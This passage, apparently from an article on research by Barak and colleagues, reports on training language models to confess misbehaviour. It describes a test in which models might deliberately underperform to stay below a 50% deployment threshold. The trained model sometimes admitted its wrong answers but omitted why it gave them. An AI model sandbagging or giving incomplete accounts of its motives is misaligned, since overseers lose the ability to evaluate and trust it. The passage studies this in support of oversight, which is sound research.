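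Barak and colleagues also tested confessions about kinds of misbehaviour outside the training tasks. Training generally made the model more likely to admit them, which suggests favourable generalisation as well as an effect of reward. One test was an apparent exception. Its rule barred deployment of any model that scored above 50%, so models might deliberately underperform. The trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. The researchers could notice the omission because they had written the rule. They warn that a model might answer every question honestly but not reveal problems nobody had thought to ask about.
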